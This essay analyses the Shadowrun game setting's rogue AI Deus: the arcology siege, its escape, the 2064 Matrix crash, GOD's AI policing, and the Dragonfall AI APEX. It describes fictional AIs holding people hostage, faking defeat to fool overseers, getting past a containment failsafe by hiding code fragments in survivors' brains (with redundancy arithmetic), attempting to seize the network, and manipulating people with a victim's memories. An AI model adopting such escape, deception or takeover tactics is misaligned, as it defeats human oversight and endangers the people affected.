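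Renraku also had commercial reasons to keep quiet. In April, with the army still outside its tower, a senior figure at the rival corporation Fuchi bought four million Renraku shares, and Renraku began to acquire large parts of Fuchi. This would have been much harder if the world had known that Renraku's own software was holding a hundred thousand people. The government had little standing to object to a cover story, because it had used one itself. In 2055 the FBI had shut down the Universal Brotherhood, an organisation it discovered was controlled by insect spirits, and told the public that the problem was financial corruption.

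The secrecy mattered most to the people making decisions at the cordon. A soldier who thinks terrorists have seized a building expects them to tire, run short of food and argue with each other. He also treats a civilian who stumbles out as someone to rescue.

### The Banded

Deus rebuilt whole floors of the arcology. Some became what the sourcebook calls "zombie rooms", where it held residents and brainwashed them through implants in their nervous systems. Others became mazes with no obvious purpose except to torment the people inside. The factories kept working, but now made hardware and new kinds of drone for Deus.

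The residents Deus controlled are called the Banded, and the colour of their artificial eyes marks their jobs. Soldiers, including the five who attacked the cordon, have blue eyes. Engineers and administrators have green eyes, and otaku have white. Otaku usually develop their gift for the Matrix when young, without anyone's help, and lose it around the age of twenty. Deus instead created otaku by surgically altering children it had trapped. It gave its favourites their own virtual kingdoms inside the host, which may have seemed generous to teenagers imprisoned in their own home.

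Before the takeover, Deus had made at least one otaku, who calls himself Ronin. In fan retellings, he broke free of Deus's control when he realised what it was planning. Renraku therefore missed both the change in Deus's loyalties and the fact that it was already altering a human being while the company still thought it was running the lifts. Asking what had happened to Ronin could have revealed a great deal that an audit of Deus's code might have missed.

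Deus never controlled everyone in the arcology. Some of Renraku's wealthiest surviving managers hid in a secret bunker with a large stock of weapons, and a resistance movement ran safehouses and cells throughout the building to free other prisoners. Rescuers therefore couldn't assume that an armed person inside was working for Deus.

### Why a barrier for data was the wrong barrier

Renraku designed the failsafe to detect a program trying to leave. It could not detect a soldier with blue eyes walking out of a door, because she sends nothing through the Matrix. She carries Deus's orders in her head, and once outside she can rent a flat, connect a computer or hire someone to do a job. Both sides employed shadowrunners, the criminals for hire whom most players of the game portray, and some of those Deus hired were looking for a way to get it out.

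The Banded came and went by routes the army never discovered, even though its cordon of guards and barricades was made to stop people. The Ork Underground, a community that lives beneath Seattle, guarded at least one hidden entrance that even a complete ring of soldiers at street level would have missed.

Even a better cordon could have let Deus's agents through, because its soldiers were there partly to let people out. They could shut off every cable and shoot down every drone without hurting a hostage, but treating everyone who left as an enemy would have meant giving up on the rescue. Checking eye colour would have helped only until Deus sent someone whose eyes it hadn't altered. To screen survivors properly, the army would have had to search their implants, and perhaps their minds, for instructions they might not know about.

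The search also had to continue after the siege. In January 2062, eight months after the building was retaken, hackers watching the survivors learned that Deus had hidden a network among the survivors, according to the Shadowrun Wiki, which cites the later sourcebook *System Failure*. That August, Renraku and another corporation, Shiawase, were still purging their staff of Deus's infiltrators, who had passed through the cordon as rescued hostages.

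### How the 1998 sourcebook tells it

*Renraku Arcology: Shutdown* is 88 pages long, and about 70 of them are documents from inside the fictional world: promotional material for the arcology, a news article, a resident's diary, a conversation from a corporate meeting, discussions on Shadowland, and debriefings of people who went in. Only the last chapter, "Game Information", is in the designers' own voice. It has statistics for the drones and enemies and a three-page list of what is on each of the 342 floors.

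Other Shadowrun books use the same method, as Darryl noted in a review for the gaming site EN World, but it suits this story particularly well because nearly everyone in it knows only part of what is happening. The residents know about their own floor but can't tell anyone outside. The executives know what they built and have reason to say little about it. The hackers on Shadowland talk freely, but they are mostly guessing. A reader who combines these accounts understands the siege better than anyone taking part in it.

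Even the page order seems to help with this. According to the Shadowrun Wiki's references, the February rumours appear on pages 27 to 31, but the attack on the cordon, which happened three weeks earlier, appears on page 49. Readers would therefore already suspect an AI when they reached the five fighters, though the soldiers at the cordon may not have.

The advertisements are probably reliable about where the shops are, since Renraku had no reason to lie about that, but they are useless for judging safety. A resident's diary is good evidence of what Deus did to people, though not of why. The game chapter confirms that Deus is an AI.

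The documents take up a lot of room. A gamemaster could fit the timeline on two pages and might prefer maps, and a player who reads the documents learns the secret that the group is supposed to uncover. A publisher's description, repeated by the retailer Dragon's Trove, suggests that instead of solving the whole crisis, players might rescue trapped relatives, recover abandoned research, or just get out alive. In each case, the siege would go on without them.

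### Storm, starve, negotiate or destroy

Renraku and the UCAS army both tried to retake the arcology by force, and Deus held them off. The building was hard to attack because Deus controlled the lifts and could lock doors behind anyone climbing its 342 floors. An army could eventually blast its way up the stairs, but the defenders were a greater difficulty because many of them were hostages. Every blue-eyed soldier the army shot was someone it had come to save, and Deus could replace each one with another resident.

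After the assaults failed, the besiegers more or less waited, which must have seemed more humane. But the blockade put almost no pressure on Deus and left it free to continue its experiments. A blockade works on human hostage-takers because they get hungry along with their captives. Deus didn't eat, and its power came from reactors under its own tower. If supplies had run out, the hostages would have starved, beginning with those who were no use to Deus.

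The Shadowrun Wiki mentions estimates that as few as 1,600 people survived. Even starting from the lower count of 90,000, about 175 people would then have died on an average day of the siege. At that rate, an assault that ended the siege but killed ten thousand hostages would have killed as many people as two months of waiting. The estimate may be far too low, since fan retellings have Deus hiding parts of itself in thousands of survivors. But if ten thousand lived, the average would still be more than 150 deaths a day. The commanders outside probably didn't know how fast people were dying. They were holding back to protect hostages they couldn't count, which made sense only while most of the hostages were still alive.

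The besiegers could have tried to negotiate with Deus, but no account of the siege mentions it. Deus hired people in Seattle, so it could presumably have received a message. It isn't obvious what either side could have offered. Renraku could have offered to remove the failsafe, which was Deus's grievance, but that would have meant releasing an AI that was turning children into servants. A smaller bargain, such as medicine in exchange for a few hundred prisoners, would have been easier to accept but might still have been a trap, because Deus would have chosen which prisoners to send. Renraku would also have had to admit that it was talking to Deus.

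The remaining option was to destroy the tower, for which the UCAS had a recent and discouraging precedent. In August 2055, a corporate security team set off a small nuclear warhead in a huge nest of insect spirits in Chicago. According to Wikipedia, the blast failed to have the expected effect, and a swarm poured out into the city. The next day, the government shut most of Chicago's population behind army barricades and kept them there for two and a half years. The corporation Ares finally attacked the spirits with a bacterium, which also devastated the city's ghouls.

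Deus was in some ways a better target for a bomb than the insects. It couldn't fly out of a hole in the wall, and if the failsafe and the host really confined it, destroying the arcology early would have killed it. But that would also have killed about a hundred thousand people. The number of hostages fell only as Deus killed them, and meanwhile it was placing more of its servants outside, where a bomb on the tower wouldn't reach them. By the time few hostages were left, bombing the arcology would have been much less likely to end the threat.

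The kill codes were a much better option than these, but nobody used them for sixteen months. Aneki spent much of that time in Tibet, where both Wikipedia and the Shadowrun Wiki say he was convalescing. He may have been too ill to act, or he may have had no way into the building until a group of rebel otaku helped him. Nobody else seems to have had the codes. Renraku had left its last safeguard with one man, which protected it from misuse but made it unavailable when he left.

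Aneki came back on 7 May 2061, entered the arcology that month with the otaku, and disabled Deus. He then killed himself. The public credited Sherman Huang, who was soon a leading candidate for Aneki's job. Renraku and the UCAS government argued over who should pay for the siege. When Renraku wouldn't offer enough, the government took the arcology. The city turned two hundred of the floors into public housing. The army kept the reactors, and the highest floors stayed sealed.

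## How Deus got out and the Matrix crashed again

While the army waited outside the arcology, Deus altered the brains of thousands of residents to store parts of its code. When the siege ended in May 2061, soldiers led these people out of the building, and Deus left with them. Three and a half years later it tried to take over the whole Matrix.

FASA published this part of the story in *Brainscan* (2000), a campaign of five linked adventures for Shadowrun's third edition. Dragons Trove's retail listing reproduces the publisher's blurb, which hints at the method: "What if your brain had an off switch, and someone else held the remote?"

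### The raid that Deus wanted

Accounts differ on who defeated Deus in the arcology. In Wikipedia's version, Inazo Aneki used his kill codes with help from the otaku alliance Overwatch, while anonymous shadowrunners played a crucial part but got no public credit. Fan retellings say the shadowrunners, who are the player characters, did most of the work, and give a larger part to the decker Dodger and to Megaera, the damaged AI he had once freed.

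In these retellings, Ronin, the first otaku Deus made, leads Overwatch. The team enters the arcology and finds one of Deus's designers, who has been trapped there since the doors closed. They take the Mousetrap, a cyberdeck built to control the AI, from him. Two resistance groups help them past the drones and the Banded, the residents under Deus's control. Then Sebastien, an otaku who had apparently deserted Deus to join Overwatch, betrays them. Deus's servants capture some of the team, drug them, fit them with implants and prepare them for brainwashing. The captives wake up in the virtual world where Deus lives, and the rest of the team joins them there for a last battle. Megaera enters the fight shortly before the end. The team seems to trap Deus in the Mousetrap, but Megaera vanishes as well.

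The kill codes and the Mousetrap might be two parts of one plan, in which the codes disabled Deus and the deck held what was left of it. They might also be two writers' different accounts of how Deus was stopped.

Either way, the players have to trust people whose loyalty they can't check. Ronin and Sebastien both once served Deus, and both claim to have broken away. Ronin has, but Deus still controls Sebastien's mind. Sebastien may not know this, so questioning him might reveal nothing. Dodger is on the right side, but he loves Megaera and may care more about saving her than about stopping Deus. The resistance fighters have spent more than a year in a building where any of their friends could come back as a spy. The players would have little chance of getting through the arcology without any of this help, but they could still keep their plans from anyone who had only just changed sides.

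Deus had wanted the raid to happen because it needed the world to think it was beaten, and losing a hard fight was more convincing than suddenly going silent. The survivors left believing they had captured it. What they saw supported this, since Deus no longer controlled the building and the army could finally free the prisoners.

The raid may even have triggered the escape. Megaera's code ended up in the same altered brains as Deus's, which Deus had not planned. She joined the battle only near its end, so the transfer probably happened then. If so, Deus had prepared the carriers but stayed in the arcology until its enemies arrived. The runners could hardly have guessed this, and if they had left Deus alone, it would have kept experimenting on the prisoners.

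### A mind in thousands of pieces

The besiegers were watching for armed fighters, drones and data connections, and Renraku's failsafe monitored for a program trying to leave. Neither could stop a program that left in pieces. A thorough search of a survivor might have found an unfamiliar implant, but many of the prisoners had implants, and Deus had experimented on the rest. A technician who managed to read the stored code would have found only a fragment, which might do nothing by itself.

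The rogue AIs of Cyberpunk also hide in inert files, or spores, but each spore can grow into a new AI on its own. Deus had to reunite the pieces of itself that people carried. This made it vulnerable to losing carriers, so it probably gave the same piece to several people.

The published accounts give no numbers, but an invented example shows how much copies would help. Suppose Deus divided its code into 1,000 pieces and gave each to one person. If one carrier in ten died, disappeared or was caught, Deus would lose about 100 pieces. If it instead gave each piece to five people, and the losses were random, the chance of losing all five copies of a given piece would be one in 100,000. Deus would then have about a 99 percent chance of keeping every piece, even after losing about 500 of its 5,000 carriers.

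That scheme would take 5,000 carriers, which fits the "thousands" in fan retellings but exceeds the lowest estimate of survivors, 1,600. If the low estimate is right, Deus had far fewer copies to spare and the authorities had a much easier job. A clinic examining twenty people a day could have seen every survivor in less than three months.

Instead, the authorities seem to have worried more about the building. They kept parts of it closed even after the city moved 150,000 people on welfare into the rest. According to the Shadowrun Wiki, Task Force Seattle didn't claim that the tower was safe until 2076. Meanwhile, the survivors returned to their lives, and some went back to work for Renraku.

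Over the next few years, Deus and Megaera both reassembled themselves in the carriers' minds. Carriers loyal to Deus and the otaku who still served it hunted the carriers who favoured Megaera, who hunted them in return. The killings presumably looked like unrelated murders to the police. Even for those who knew about the carriers, the surest way to stop Deus was to kill or lock up people it had already held hostage. Hackers learned of the network in January 2062, and two corporations were searching their staff for infiltrators that summer, but no general search followed.

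### Three plots and a share sale

Fantasy Productions published the sequel, *System Failure*, in 2005. According to the bookseller AbeBooks, the book describes the events behind the technological changes in Shadowrun's fourth edition. Its three main plotlines, according to Catalyst's description, are a struggling corporation's drastic decision, the return of an AI "thought to be dead", and an attack by apocalyptic terrorists.

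The struggling corporation is presumably Novatech, which Richard Villiers had set up in 2059 as he took over large parts of his old company, Fuchi. In 2064 Novatech went public on the East Coast Stock Exchange in Boston. The exchange upgraded its computers to handle the enormous traffic it expected. According to Fandom's fan-edited article *Matrix Crash 2.0*, the upgrade accidentally made them powerful enough to support an AI. Deus planned to invade the exchange during the sale and use it to become a virtual god.

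The exchange's mistake was serious but not foolish, since hardly anyone outside knew that Deus was alive and the exchange had no ordinary reason to ask whether its new computers could house an AI. Somebody who did know could have warned it. Deus needed an ultraviolet host, the rare kind of system it had occupied in the arcology, and watching the few ultraviolet hosts would have been much easier than finding thousands of carriers. The watchers would also have had to track systems that were about to become powerful enough to house Deus.

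Deus had a rival in Pax, a prominent otaku among the Banded who had lost interest in serving it. She wanted to crash the Matrix and replace it with one of her own design. She allied herself with Winternight, a cult trying to bring about Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth. The allies agreed only on crashing the Matrix. Pax needed a world with computers in it for her new Matrix, while in fan retellings Winternight had placed nuclear bombs near tectonic plate boundaries to set off catastrophic earthquakes.

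Their main weapon against the Matrix was a computer worm called Jörmungandr, after the serpent that surrounds the world in the same myths. Wikipedia attributes the worm to Winternight, while fan retellings credit Pax and her group of otaku, Ex Pacis. Winternight also set off electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which burn out electronics, at major points in the network. An operator can remove a worm from a working machine and restore the data from a backup, but not if a pulse has destroyed the machine. But a worm can spread to connected systems that are too far away for a pulse to reach.

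According to Fandom, the crash came on 2 November 2064. Catalyst's description of *System Failure* also gives 2064, but Phoenix Gaming Club's timeline puts it in 2063. According to fan accounts, Deus and Megaera finished reassembling themselves in the exchange's computers just as Pax's worm got in. The two AIs, the worm, and many deckers and otaku fought until the system collapsed with thousands of users still connected.

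The role of Mirage, the oldest of Shadowrun's AIs, is less clear. TV Tropes lists it with Deus and Megaera as having vanished in the crash. Fandom says that "rival AIs" opposed Deus, a phrase that could include Mirage, but Wikipedia names only Megaera as Deus's opponent. Mirage began as a program for fighting a network-destroying virus, and Jörmungandr was the same kind of threat, but that doesn't show what Mirage did that day.

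The three plots came together on one day mostly because of the share sale. It was expected to be the biggest event in the history of the Matrix, and everyone knew the date in advance. Deus wanted the extra computing power, and the terrorists wanted to strike when the most people and money depended on the network. Pax may also have known about Deus's plan from her time as its servant.

The plots also interfered with each other. Without the worm, Deus might have won, since nothing suggests that Megaera could have beaten it alone. So the attack that wrecked the Matrix probably also saved it from a hostile ruler, though nobody involved seems to have intended that. Without Deus, Winternight could still have attacked with its pulses and bombs, but it would have lacked Pax and probably had a weaker worm or none.

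### What the crash destroyed

Trains derailed, planes crashed and power plants shut down. Fandom gives no death toll, and it would be hard to separate deaths caused by the network failure from those caused by Winternight's other attacks, which included biological weapons. According to the blurb for a later campaign book, in PaperBackSwap's *Emergence*, the crash ruined millions of lives. Some people died in the Matrix or went insane, and others lost everything they owned or had their identities erased. A person's legal existence in this society depends on a database entry, so losing the entry could also mean losing a home and a job.

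Some corporations lost more than others. Lucien Cross, the head of Cross Applied Technologies, died in a plane crash, and his rival Ares took over much of the company. Wuxing suffered some setbacks but grew by absorbing failed businesses. Novatech's share sale had attracted the attack, but the money it raised stabilised the company. Novatech later merged with Transys Neuronet and Erika, the two firms that had developed a wireless replacement for the Matrix.

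Saeder-Krupp, a corporation majority-owned by a dragon, had a secret kill switch for its part of the Matrix, and its networks survived almost intact. Fandom doesn't explain how the switch worked, but it probably cut the company off from everyone else. Renraku's failsafe depended on predicting what one AI would do, but disconnecting a network works against an AI, a worm or a human intruder, as long as somebody does it in time. Disconnecting a network doesn't protect anyone outside it, and because Saeder-Krupp kept the switch secret, other companies couldn't copy it.

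### The Crash of 2029

The world of Shadowrun had lost its computer network once before. On 8 February 2029 a virus began to destroy systems across the world, and Phoenix Gaming Club blames it for the collapse of many governments and corporations. What remained of the United States and Canada merged the following year.

The American government responded with Echo Mirage, a project of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. In August 2029 a presidential order drafted talented hackers from companies and universities, and 32 of them completed the training. They fought the virus through the first cyberterminals, which connected a person's mind directly to the network. Each terminal filled a room, and its user had to lie in a sensory deprivation tank.

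Eighteen minutes after the team first engaged the virus, four members were dead. According to Wikipedia, their data logs showed that the virus could kill a person through the connection, and that no existing security system could even slow down someone using a cyberterminal. The survivors went back in and destroyed the virus in late 2031, almost three years after the crash began. Only seven of them were left, so if all 32 took part, more than three-quarters of the team died.

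In one respect, Echo Mirage had an easier enemy than the defenders of 2064. As far as anyone knew, the virus had no allies and no hidden copy in people's heads, so the team could make progress by removing it from one system after another. The defenders of 2064 had no comparable target. Removing the worm would not have repaired burnt-out hardware, and doing both would still not have found Deus. People in 2029 also knew they were in an emergency, while most people in 2064 learned about Deus after the damage was done, if at all.

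Defeating the virus helped create the conditions for the second disaster. Cyberterminals shrank to the size of a desk by 2031 and a keyboard by 2050, and people outside the government could soon buy them.

In 2034 Villiers was a shareholder in Matrix Systems, the Boston company that released the first cyberterminal on the grey market. After its two main shareholders died in what Wikipedia calls "unrelated accidents", he used the cyberterminal technology to buy a third of Fuchi. Thirty years later, Deus exploited his share sale.

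### Which failure mattered most

Renraku's design of Deus did the most harm to the people in the arcology. The company gave Deus control of the doors, the air and the drones, then threatened to kill it if it left. If Renraku had limited that control, Deus could have become just as angry, but it couldn't have imprisoned a hundred thousand people. The design didn't make the Second Crash inevitable, though, because people had several later chances to stop Deus.

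Many people died in the siege, and Deus's agents still got through. But a tighter cordon would probably not have prevented the final escape, because the carriers left as rescued hostages after the fighting ended.

The biggest cause of Deus's return was the belief that the matter was closed. For three and a half years, the authorities could have examined the survivors, warned the owners of powerful computers, or at least asked why Deus had built a network in people's heads if it expected to stay in the tower. These measures would have been far easier than another siege, and from January 2062 there was evidence to justify them.

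Secrecy is the best rival explanation because it helped sustain that belief. Renraku had hidden the nature of its enemy from the soldiers, and the public credited an executive with the victory. The shadowrunners who had seen inside the arcology were anonymous criminals, so an official inquiry was unlikely to hear from them. But openness would not have been enough, because even the runners, who knew more about Deus than almost anyone, thought they had caught it.

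Deus may also have survived the 2064 crash. Phoenix Gaming Club records that the crash destroyed it, but Wikipedia's timeline already lists Deus as "apparently destroyed" in 2061. Nobody has seen Deus or Megaera since the exchange collapsed. Some characters suspect that Deus still exists, and Dodger is still searching for Megaera.

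## Policing, rights and quarantine for AIs after the crash

Deus and Megaera vanished with the old Matrix, but new AIs appeared in the wireless one that replaced it. Nobody built a Blackwall to keep them out, and it isn't obvious where one could have gone. In Cyberpunk, NetWatch gave the AIs a network that most people had already abandoned, whereas Shadowrun's wireless Matrix covers every street and connects devices that most people carry. Shadowrun's authorities therefore have to find AIs among ordinary users, as NetWatch did in 2020.

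### The year the public found out

The campaign book *Emergence* (2007) is set in 2070. According to a customer review at the retailer Paizo, its story is about the discovery of a new type of AI and of technomancers, people who can affect the wireless Matrix with their minds alone. Technomancers resemble the otaku of the old Matrix, but the blurb reproduced by PaperBackSwap attributes their ability to the Second Crash, which changed a small percentage of people. When technomancers make front-page news, paranoia and witch-hunts follow.

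The panic falls partly on technomancers, who are human and have less in common with Deus than the new AIs do. This is probably because technomancers are easier to find, since they have neighbours and addresses and an AI may not. Few members of the public would have known that an otaku, Pax, had helped cause the crash, but anyone who did could have used it against technomancers too.

According to the review, the new AIs are not godlike, as those in the third edition were. This makes each one less dangerous but harder to track. Deus needed a rare ultraviolet host, whereas a modern AI can live in a cyberdeck, a commlink or a drone, according to the fan-made campaign page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which mixes official rules with house rules. Seattle has too many of these devices for anyone to monitor them all.

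According to the page, GOD, the Matrix police, thinks any new AI might become like Deus or another AI called Sojourner. AIs that have done nothing wrong therefore start out under suspicion because of what a few others did.

### Property, outlaws and possible citizens

According to the same page, corporations regard AIs as property, GOD hunts them as abominations, and most other people don't know what to do with them. Shadowrunners are the exception because they value an AI's talents, and "value means freedom, if only for a while". An AI can therefore get some of the benefits of legal standing for as long as it is useful to criminals.

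In Shadowrun, multinational corporations have the rights of foreign governments, so one of them could presumably make an AI a citizen without any country's permission. The best reason to do so is that a recognised AI has something to lose. Renraku's failsafe gave Deus only a grievance, and Deus seized the company's arcology. An AI with citizenship and a way to complain about its treatment might never need to do that.

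It would be hard to decide which AIs should qualify. The page divides them into several types. Metasapients think enough like people to cooperate with them, and e-ghosts remember breathing, hunger and touch. Players can't choose protosapients or xenosapients as characters. Their names suggest that protosapients have simpler minds than people and that xenosapients have alien ones, and a promise from either might mean very little. E-ghosts have the simplest claim, since it would be odd for someone to lose all their rights because they now run on a computer.

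Even a cooperative AI might need things that the law couldn't easily allow. In the campaign's rules, a damaged AI repairs itself by consuming autonomous programs, other AIs or sprites (another kind of Matrix entity). The programs usually belong to somebody, and another AI might have rights. A state that recognised AIs would have to supply something for them to consume or forbid them to repair themselves.

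Punishing an AI is also difficult. Someone can restore its code after its destruction, so a death sentence might not be final. GOD holds its captives in specialised servers where they have nothing to perceive and are alone with their thoughts, which most AIs consider worse than death. A court that wanted to treat an AI as a citizen would need a milder prison.

### GOD instead of a wall

Corporations created the Grid Overwatch Division (GOD) when they divided the Matrix into grids. GOD watches what users do on those grids, and illegal actions raise a running score that represents how close it is to finding whoever is responsible. GOD can therefore pursue an intruder before it knows whether it is chasing a person or an AI, unlike the Blackwall, whose job is to identify AIs and turn them back.

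Surveillance works without a wall because AIs need the grids. According to the campaign page, the grids have enough processing power for even the mightiest AI, but most single devices don't. An AI can hide from GOD by going offline, but it can then think only as well as its hardware allows, which AIs describe as suffocating, and the device tends to burn out eventually. More powerful AIs lose more intelligence by going offline, but GOD also notices them more easily if they stay on the grids.

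An AI that stays on the grids can try to pass for human. One program in the campaign's rules helps it do this in conversation but doesn't protect it from a technical inspection. Someone who shares a device with an AI will notice that a program has loaded, but has to look more closely to learn that it is an AI. GOD's agents, known as demiGODs, therefore have little reason to question a suspect when they can examine it. They also have an attack called deicide that damages an AI's core directly.

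According to the page, GOD hunts AIs because it fears another Deus and because they threaten its control. If GOD feared only another Deus, it could leave an AI alone after years of good behaviour, or at least watch it without attacking. But a free AI threatens GOD's control however well it behaves. GOD's relentlessness fits this second reason better, although after two crashes, police concerned only with safety might also refuse to take chances.

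The same surveillance affects people who have nothing to do with AIs. *Into The Shadows*, Plemons's record of a fifth-edition campaign, describes a session from November 2019 in which a technomancer named Dell works on a stolen commlink. He recovers part of a file and combines it with another part, and the result looks like proof of crimes by a man named Brackhaven. Dell then realises that his prodding has probably alerted Overwatch, and he switches off the device. Even if nobody from GOD appears, fear of being noticed is enough to interrupt someone who is uncovering wrongdoing, which protects whoever benefits from the secret without their having to do anything.

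GOD can miss an AI that does harm without hacking. Deus made its first otaku while it was still running the arcology for Renraku, and a record of its illegal actions in the Matrix might have shown nothing unusual.

### APEX and the dead woman's face

The video game *Shadowrun: Dragonfall* (Harebrained Schemes, 2014) lets the player decide what to do with a captive AI called APEX. It takes place in Berlin in 2054, five years before Deus seized the arcology. APEX doesn't fit the fan count of only three AIs before the Second Crash. In the game, the dragon-owned corporation Saeder-Krupp designed APEX for warfare in the Matrix. Few people had heard of it because the laboratory and the project then disappeared from the records for eighteen years.

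Captivity hasn't made APEX harmless. A man named Adrian Vauclair uses it to hide a conspiracy, and it kills hackers who get too close. One of them is Monika Schäfer, who leads the player's team at the start of the game, and the player takes over after she dies. An information broker named Alice eventually traces APEX to the old laboratory. According to *Mission*, GameBanshee's walkthrough of the episode, Alice believes APEX let her find it and would otherwise have killed her too.

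APEX appears to the team as Monika, whose memories it absorbed when it killed her. It asks for its freedom and offers to help with the team's coming attack on Vauclair's manor. The player can free it by hacking two control nodes and defending the terminals while it overwrites the code that restrains it, or delete it by following detailed instructions on a clipboard in the same basement. Renraku trusted one man with its kill codes, but anyone who reached the basement could use Saeder-Krupp's instructions, which is better in an emergency if the first person to arrive is trustworthy.

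One argument for freeing APEX is that it may have killed because of its orders more than its own wishes, since its makers built it as a weapon and Vauclair used it as one. It may also hold whatever remains of Monika. The team needs its help to stop Vauclair from releasing a virus that kills dragons. If he succeeds, magical horrors that the dragons would have opposed will enter the world and drive society underground.

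However, the best evidence that Monika survives inside APEX comes from APEX itself, which killed her. Her memories would let it answer any question about her correctly, even if she no longer existed in any meaningful sense, and would help it persuade her friends. TV Tropes raises another objection, which applies even if APEX is telling the truth. Lucky Strike, a mercenary in the game, describes Monika as a hypocrite who preached anarchism while gathering power for herself. If Lucky Strike is right, an AI with Monika's personality might want to rule Berlin.

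Help with the attack is a weak reason to free APEX, because destroying it also cripples the manor's security. According to GameBanshee, a freed APEX lets the team skip a fight and a hacking run, turns some automatic guns against the enemy, and provides a combat drone as an extra companion. The site calls this help "useful but not game-changing".

Von Faustien (2016), in *so what happens if you spare apex ending wise*, asked other Steam users about the longer-term results of sparing APEX. OptoNick replied that APEX keeps its promise but also kills some hackers, which the player learns from a message board. Another user reported that it demands control of Feuerschwinge, a dragon whom Vauclair holds prisoner, and reacts badly if refused. If the player hands her over, APEX gains control of her body. One user thought that freeing APEX partly saved Berlin's anarchist state from a corporate and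 German attack, but Von Faustien remembered the city being divided in the other ending as well.

A player called frdnwsm tried both choices and found that they led to nearly the same battle. In both, the player defends the same terminals against drones and drug addicts, although APEX sends the attackers in one version and the laboratory's security does in the other. The complaint is fair. The similarity also means that anyone who frees APEX takes on a permanent risk for a small advantage, unless they think APEX deserves its freedom. Steelcoresoviet wanted a larger reward because a deal with the devil should bring large benefits at first. That would have made the decision more tempting and closer to the one Songbird's employers face in *Phantom Liberty*.

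Deletion is also hard to justify completely, because it destroys any remnant of Monika along with APEX, which killed her. Leaving APEX locked up would postpone the decision, but Vauclair could keep using it. Because the team can reach Vauclair without APEX, deletion is the safer choice for Berlin.

### Boston, where the patients may be somebody else

*Lockdown* (2015), a plot book for Shadowrun's fifth edition, extends the problem of Monika's face to a whole city. Catalyst describes people in Boston who hear voices, some babbling nonsense and others telling stories too strange to believe. Then they lose their identities as "someone or something else slips into their skin". The victims range from squatters in burned-out warehouses to heads of corporations, and nobody knows how to stop the spread. In the game, the condition is called cognitive fragmentation disorder.

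The description doesn't identify who or what replaces the victims, presumably to preserve the book's surprises. Readers who remember how Deus left Seattle will suspect an AI. The Boston setting adds to the suspicion because Deus was last known to be in the city's stock exchange, where Novatech's share sale had drawn it. Novatech's successor, NeoNET, is the corporation at the centre of the outbreak.

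The title and the description both make clear that leaving the city is difficult. Shadowrunners inside can easily find work, because frightened people will pay them well. This would weaken any quarantine, since shadowrunners are professionals at getting past guards and a rich patron who wants to leave can hire them. An AI that has replaced an executive could also hire them, using the victim's bank account.

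Guards can't just let the healthy out, because the signs of the condition are unreliable. Someone who hears voices may have an ordinary illness, a faulty implant or a reaction to drugs. Someone who has stopped hearing them may have recovered, or the intruder may have taken over and no longer need to speak. If so, the most visibly disturbed patients could be the ones who are still mostly themselves. Personal questions won't help if the intruder can read its victim's memories, as APEX could read Monika's. Friends might notice a change in behaviour, but being trapped in a panicking city also changes how most people behave.

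Even a good medical test would make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a thousand has the condition, and a test correctly classifies 95 percent of both the sick and the healthy. In a city of a million, it would find 950 of the 1,000 sick people but also wrongly identify 49,950 healthy people as sick, so about 98 percent of those who tested positive would be healthy. If the guards released everyone who tested negative, they would also release the 50 sick people the test missed, who could spread the condition.

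The same test would be much more useful in a small group. StartPlaying's *Fragmented*, an advertisement for a paid campaign with up to six players, starts from the premise that one teammate has the disorder and nobody knows who. If exactly one of six people had it, about four out of five positive results would be correct. The players could also compare what they remember from before the outbreak. The authorities in Boston lack that starting point because they don't know how many people they are looking for.

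### What each method has to know first

Quarantine requires the least knowledge at the start. The authorities in Boston need to know only roughly where the condition is, not what causes it or who has it. But they can't safely end the quarantine without a reliable test, and until then they confine many healthy people with the sick. A quarantine also fails if someone carried the condition out before the roads closed.

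GOD needs constant access to everybody's activity to know what happens on the grids. It responds to actions, so it can ignore an AI's motives and origins. This makes it fast, but it can't tell an AI that hacks to survive from one that is preparing another crash, and it learns little about an AI that breaks no rules.

Granting rights requires the most knowledge about an AI. A government has to know which AI it is dealing with, whether it will still be the same AI next year, and whether it can keep a promise. The APEX case shows how much of this an AI could fake. But an AI has a reason to come forward and answer questions if it wants legal status, and a reason to hide even harmless facts if it expects to be destroyed.

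This makes it difficult to grant AIs rights while GOD hunts them. An AI that applied for citizenship would have to disclose where it lives, and if the application failed, GOD would know where to find it. The most cooperative AIs would take that risk first, so GOD would tend to catch the ones that people had least reason to fear. A government or corporation that wanted AIs to register would first need GOD to agree not to use applications to find targets. Boston's authorities need to make a similar promise to anyone who starts hearing voices, because people will try to hide a symptom if they expect to lose their freedom for reporting it.

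## How the rules make contained AIs playable

A gamemaster who wants to use GOD or a rogue AI has to keep most of the players occupied. That was difficult in Cyberpunk 2020 because a netrunner could hack from home, and everyone else waited, sometimes for a long time, while that player and the gamemaster rolled dice. Rob Wieland calls this "the hacker problem" in his EN World review of *Cyberpunk Red*.

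In a 2019 interview with Eurogamer, excerpted in *Cyberpunk 2020 Creator Discusses Changes to Netrunning*, Pondsmith jokes that the other players go off for beer and pizza when the netrunner goes in. He blames this problem on the picture of hacking that Cyberpunk took from William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, whose hero flies through a vast cyberspace. He argues that this works in the novel because nearly everyone in it does the same. For RED, he says, "we needed to force the Netrunner to be with the group" and share its risks.

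R. Talsorian Games' *Kitbashing* (2019), a preview of RED's hacking rules, uses the loss of the Old Net to explain why a netrunner now has to travel to each local network and plug in. V3.0 had already wrecked the Net in 2005, so the designers can't have invented the crash for this purpose. More likely, they realised that the broken network they had inherited solved their oldest problem with the rules.

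Shadowrun's fourth edition solved the problem while keeping the worldwide network. Its most important servers often have no outside connection, so the hacker usually has to go in with the team. In *The Great Tabletop Hackaton*, a blogger plays a similar break-in under several sets of hacking rules and times each run. With the fourth-edition rules, the hacker locks himself in a toilet stall and starts by hacking his visitor's badge. The run took 17 minutes of real time when nobody noticed him and 31 when the security server did.

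The blogger assumes that the rest of the team needs 50 minutes for a quiet job and 90 for one that ends in a gunfight. Either way, the hacker gets about a quarter of the session, which is fair in a group of four. These times are probably too short for a real group, since one person played every part and nobody stopped to argue about the plan. Still, they suggest that Cyberpunk could have kept its global Net and fixed the hacker problem another way. The broken Net also gives the gamemaster a supply of rogue AIs.

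### A network built in floors

RED calls a local network an architecture. The gamemaster prepares it as a list of floors, each with one obstacle or object, such as a password, a file, a hostile program or the controls for a camera. The netrunner has to stay within about six metres of an access point. She starts on the top floor and has to deal with each obstacle before moving down. She doesn't know what is below until she gets there, unless she looks ahead with Pathfinder, a function of her cyberdeck.

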